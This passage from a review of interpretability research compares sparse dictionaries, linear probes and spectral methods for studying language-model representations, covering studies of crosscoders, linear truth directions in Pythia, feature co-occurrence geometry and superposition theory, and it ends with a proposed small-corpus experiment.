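The case for dictionaries is weaker still. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the last layer of three Pythia models and looked for the feature that best matched each probe's estimate. The average correlation stayed below 0.8 for every kind, and was highest for the one that also encouraged features to depend on one another. In a related proposal, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) models the hidden state as a mixture of the log probabilities of individual concepts, which a suitable method could separate. But neither derivation implies that the mixture is sparse. When a concept is clearly absent, its log probability is a large negative number, whereas a sparse autoencoder would represent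 its absence with a zero.

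## How the methods have been combined and what could still be tried

The three methods have different weaknesses, so researchers can use one to check or explain the results of another. *Learning to Read Out*, for example, combined a dictionary with probes and readout swaps. Some other studies have used probes to check a crosscoder or a theory of training, and others have used spectral clustering to group a dictionary's features.

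### Probes as a check on a dictionary

Ge and colleagues treat a feature's decoder norm at a checkpoint as its strength there. To test this, they trained a linear probe at each checkpoint for each of the 6,144 features in a crosscoder fitted to the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Each probe used only that checkpoint's hidden state to predict whether the feature was active. If decoder norms measure strength, the probes should make larger errors at checkpoints where the norm is small, and they did. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

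This check is not independent, because the labels came from the crosscoder. Suppose a feature responds to plural nouns in the finished model, while the early hidden states only distinguish words ending in "-s". Those states would still predict the feature's activity fairly well. Both the probe and the decoder norm would then suggest that the feature existed early, although the model had not yet learned to distinguish plural nouns from other words ending in "-s". The high correlation may also be partly due to the turning point at step 1,000, if both quantities change sharply there.

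A stricter test would use labels from outside the crosscoder. A researcher could compare the norms of the crosscoder's plural features with the accuracy of probes trained on hand-labelled nouns.

### A theory of truth, tested with probes

Linear probes can separate true statements from false ones in many language models. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked why next-token prediction would produce a linear direction for truth. Their explanation relies on the co-occurrence of statements rather than words. If true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false near false, a model that detects an unreliable passage can better predict its next claim.

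They built a toy language in which each sequence contains two facts, such as "The capital city of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both answers are correct. Otherwise both are random. When there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading lowers a model's loss on the second answer by:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

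The benefit of distinguishing true from false sequences is largest, at one bit, when half the sequences are true. When 99% are true, the benefit is only 0.08 bits, but small transformers still learned the distinction.

In a simplified one-layer transformer, the contributions of a subject and its correct answer partly cancel, so the model's internal vector is shorter after a true fact than after a false one. Layer normalisation then rescales the vector to a fixed length. Suppose one component always equals 1, while the rest of the vector has length 1 after a true fact and 2 after a false one. Rescaling the whole vector to length 1 changes that component to 0.71 after a true fact and 0.45 after a false one, so a linear probe can use it to distinguish true facts from false ones. The rescaling also enlarges the scores after a true fact, which makes the model more confident in what it has memorised.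 Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no linear probe could separate the two cases in this model without the normalisation.

When they trained all the parameters of a one-layer transformer, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. They then looked for the same two phases in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using groups of four factual statements in which the earlier statements were either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model completed the last statement correctly and how well a probe could tell which kind of context came before it:

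| Step | Correct completions | Probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two measures rise together, without the long delay of the toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that Pythia's training keeps introducing new facts, so memorisation never finishes. The earliest probe scores are also noisy, since guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Truth became gradually easier to decode over many layers, and the researchers found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia. The probes therefore weakly support the predicted order but do not support the predicted mechanism.

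The premise that falsehoods cluster also needs better evidence. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels mark events that the article presents as not having happened, such as a cancelled meeting, which an article can report accurately.

Experiments on Llama 3 8B give more persuasive evidence of how models use the direction. The correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements tended to raise the correct answer's probability again. This shows that the direction influences the output, but not that it formed because false statements occur together in training text. Training small transformers on text in which true and false statements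 mix freely would test that explanation more directly.

### Clusters of features that occur together

Spectral methods can also organise the features of a dictionary. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on a middle layer of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active in the same block of 256 tokens. For each pair they calculated the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two features occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always occur together. If two features are each active in 20 of 100 blocks, phi is 0 when they share 4 blocks and 0.69 when they share 15.

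Spectral clustering, which groups items using the eigenvectors of a table of similarities, divided the features into two large groups, one active mostly on code and mathematics and the other mostly on English prose. With three groups, the prose features split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

The clustering had used only the features' activity, so Li and colleagues could test whether the features' directions contained the same information. They trained a logistic regression, in effect a probe on the dictionary, to predict a feature's group from its direction. On held-out features, it outperformed a version trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations. Features that occur together therefore tend to point in related directions. This number doesn't measure how strong the relationship is, because with thousands of features even a modest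 relationship would be many standard deviations from chance.

Li and colleagues searched the dictionary for finer structure, in the form of parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", and found mostly noise. In the model's early hidden states, differences in word length obscured such patterns. The patterns became much clearer after a method that uses labels for the relations removed the irrelevant directions. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why any of this structure forms.

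*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) represented each feature of a GPT-2 dictionary as a graph of the tokens that occur together near its strongest activations. Clustering these graphs recovered groups, such as code-like templates, that clustering by direction missed. But clustering by each feature's token counts gave purer clusters overall, so the co-occurrence information did not clearly help.

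### From co-occurring words to overlapping directions

The closest link between sparse features and co-occurrence comes from a model whose features are known in advance. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained an autoencoder on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia. It had to compress each list x into a few hundred dimensions and rebuild it:

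x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each word's vector is a column of W. The reconstruction of "Christmas" depends on the squared length of its own vector and on its overlap with the vector of every other word present. Suppose the squared length is 0.6 and the overlap with "December" is 0.4. When both words are present, the overlap supplies the missing 0.4. When only "December" is present, the same 0.4 is a false signal, which the ReLU can remove if b is negative enough. Overlap can help here because the words tend to occur together, whereas the usual account of superposition treats it only as a source of error.

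Without the ReLU, the best solution is a familiar spectral method, projection onto the leading principal components of word co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues found that the ReLU version approaches this solution when it has few dimensions, or when training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay favors the projection because it needs smaller weights. Compressing 10,000 words into the leading 200 components requires a total squared vector length of 200, while giving every word a vector of length 1 and using the ReLU to filter out the errors requires 10,000.

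A smaller experiment showed the transition between the two solutions. The data had 12 features correlated in a cycle, like the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle, as the principal components predict. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, as in some of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues studied. With 12, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Elhage and colleagues had already observed that correlated features collapse into their principal component when a network has too few dimensions to represent them separately.

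In the Wikipedia experiment, the model used different solutions for different words. With 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU. Neither spectral analysis nor the standard picture of superposition would have fully described this model.

Prieto and colleagues also show that a recognisable shape need not come from co-occurrence. They trained a small network to classify whether one US city lies north-west, south-east and so on of another, using each pair of cities only once so that no pair co-occurred more than any other. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Removing the two coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%, while keeping only those directions left it at 93%. A map in a model's vectors can therefore come from the statistics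 of place names or from a task that requires coordinates, and finding the map with a probe does not show which of the two produced it.

### What a sparse dictionary should learn

In the autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues, the features are words. Two theories from 2026 address the more general question of which features a dictionary will learn when we don't know what the vectors are made of.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model has a fixed set of basic features, or atoms, and that each vector is a sum of at most K of them. They proved that if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. A dictionary too small to hold all the atoms should find the most common ones first. With m features, it recovers atom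 i if:

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of texts in which atom i is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms rarer than the m-th most common, and C is a constant. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to i^(−1.5), a dictionary of 131,072 features is guaranteed to recover only about 50 atoms, ignoring C, although dictionaries recovered far more in simulations.

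The theory predicts that many features of a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on vectors from two embedding models, which convert a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in each of the five larger sizes, up to 131,072. This is compatible with the disagreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds, because unstable features tend to be rare.

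A second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the atoms common in both. The dictionaries shared 26 to 59% of their features. Principal components fitted to the same pairs of datasets usually shared none, and never more than 15%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to spectral analysis, because a small change in the data can rotate components with nearly equal weights. Comparing the spaces spanned by the leading components would be a better test.

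Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, does not assume that atoms exist. The theory starts from the standard loss, with a penalty on total activation, and derives conditions that the features of any optimal dictionary must meet. For two features whose directions are separated by an angle θ, the value of −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

(z₂ − average of z₂) / (average of z₂)

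on inputs where feature 1 is off. Here z₂ is the activation of feature 2, and its lowest value is zero. Suppose feature 2 is "red", active at strength 1 in 10% of inputs, and unrelated to feature 1. The expression then ranges from −1 to 9, so every angle is allowed. Now let feature 1 be "dog" and feature 2 "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the expression is always −1. The condition requires cos θ = 1, which means that the two directions must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a general feature and a special case that only ever occurs with it. Feature splitting and absorption both avoid such pairs.

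Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of 3,700 features violated it on the kind of text used to train the autoencoder. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and became more common when the autoencoder received hidden states from other layers. Checking for violations could thus be a low-compute way to detect that a dictionary does not suit the data. Someone who applies a dictionary from a finished model to an early checkpoint could use the same check, although Dorrell did not test this.

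The two theories seem to disagree about hierarchies. Peng and colleagues predict that sufficiently large dictionaries contain both general and specific features, and they found 114,762 such pairs in their largest dictionary for one model. They also saw a feature for the prefix "a" weaken as dictionaries grew, then return at the largest sizes. The theories probably differ because they enforce sparsity differently. Dorrell's loss penalises total activation, so it penalises separate "animal" and "dog" features more than a single combined one. The dictionaries of Peng and colleagues only limit the number of active features, so a general feature adds no penalty if the limit is high enough. The "a" feature no longer weakened when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active features as the largest, which supports this explanation. A missing general feature may therefore reflect the researcher's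 choice of penalty rather than the model's organisation.

Peng and colleagues predict which features a dictionary finds from how often each is active, while Dorrell uses how features are active together. Both theories take that activity as given, so neither connects a dictionary to the training text. We still lack a way to calculate from the text which features a language model will form and when they will occur together.

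### A proposed experiment with all three methods

The small-corpus experiment proposed below could supply part of this missing link. Zhao and Thrampoulidis computed the centred support matrix for small samples of real text, but did not fit a dictionary or train probes. No published study appears to have applied all three methods throughout the training of a model whose support matrix is known.

Like those samples, the corpus would have 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts. Each training example would be one of these contexts followed by a next word. The researcher would compute the centred support matrix and a table of frequencies, because frequencies probably matter more early in training. The researcher would then train small transformers of two widths on the corpus. One width would be 1,024 dimensions, which is more than the number of words, as the theory requires. The other would be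 64, so the model would have to discard distinctions or store them in superposition. Each model would need several seeds and about 30 checkpoints, spaced so that each leading singular dimension is predicted to be learned between a different pair of checkpoints. Some runs should use plain gradient descent, since the optimiser could otherwise explain a failed prediction.

The researcher would fit crosscoders to these checkpoints using several random seeds. A crosscoder with 4,096 features for 30 checkpoints of the wider model would have about 250 million parameters, which is small enough for a single graphics processor.

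Two sets of probes would complete the design. One would predict ordinary labels, such as singular or plural and past or present, and the other would predict the sign of each context on each leading singular dimension. A group defined by several signs needs one probe per dimension, because a single flat boundary usually cannot isolate such a group. The order in which the probes succeed would be the informative result. High accuracy at the end of training would show little, because the theory predicts that all these signs are linearly readable by then. As controls, the researcher would use random rotations of the leading dimensions and test every probe on held-out contexts.

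The results would support the spectral view most if the dimensions became decodable in order of singular value and each of the crosscoder's features appeared at the same time as the dimensions it combines. The view predicts that the narrow model will keep the leading dimensions and lose the rest. It also makes the unusual prediction that repeating existing sentences in the text should affect early training but not the final arrangement of the vectors, because repetition changes the frequency table but not the support matrix. Adding new contexts for the same distinction changes both the table and the matrix.

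Zhao and colleagues predict that contexts with the same possible next words merge within a particular subspace, which offers another test. If "Tom ate the" and "Lily ate the" can precede the same words, then late in training, crosscoder features within that subspace should respond equally to both, however they respond earlier.

The results would favour the dictionary view if the same features recurred across seeds, pointed in directions that no single singular dimension matches, and began at about the same time regardless of singular value. The narrow model would also keep many rare distinctions in overlapping directions, and removing one feature would damage a specific kind of prediction. Work by Prieto and colleagues suggests that the outcome may depend on width and weight decay, so the experiment should vary both.

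Probing would be most useful if a human concept such as tense were easy to decode and removing it damaged the model's predictions, even though no single dimension or feature matched it. The model would then rely on the concept, but a researcher would have to know what to look for to find it.

Each view could be partly right, since singular dimensions might grow in the predicted order while features begin together. The small corpus also favours the spectral account because the corpus's contexts repeat. A second version could start every example with a unique number, as in the artificial languages of *Structure Before Collapse*, so that no full context repeated.

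### What agreement between the methods cannot show

All three methods look for linear structure. Agreement among them on a concept is good evidence that the concept has a linear form in that model, but weak evidence that models represent concepts linearly in general, because the comparison would miss concepts stored in another form.

Suppose a model has two coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and stores a concept as whether their signs match. The four combinations form a square, with matching signs at one pair of opposite corners and differing signs at the other. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, and spectral analysis singles out no direction in the plane because the singular values are equal. A dictionary might learn one feature for each corner, but a researcher would have to notice that opposite corners belong to the same group. The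 three methods' lists would still agree, even though none would include the concept.

Evidence that doesn't assume linearity is therefore more useful than another linear method. A nonlinear probe with suitable controls could find concepts that the linear methods miss. Researchers can also examine the part of a model's activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4. If much of the model's performance depends on that part, agreement between methods about the rest is weak evidence about how the whole model works.
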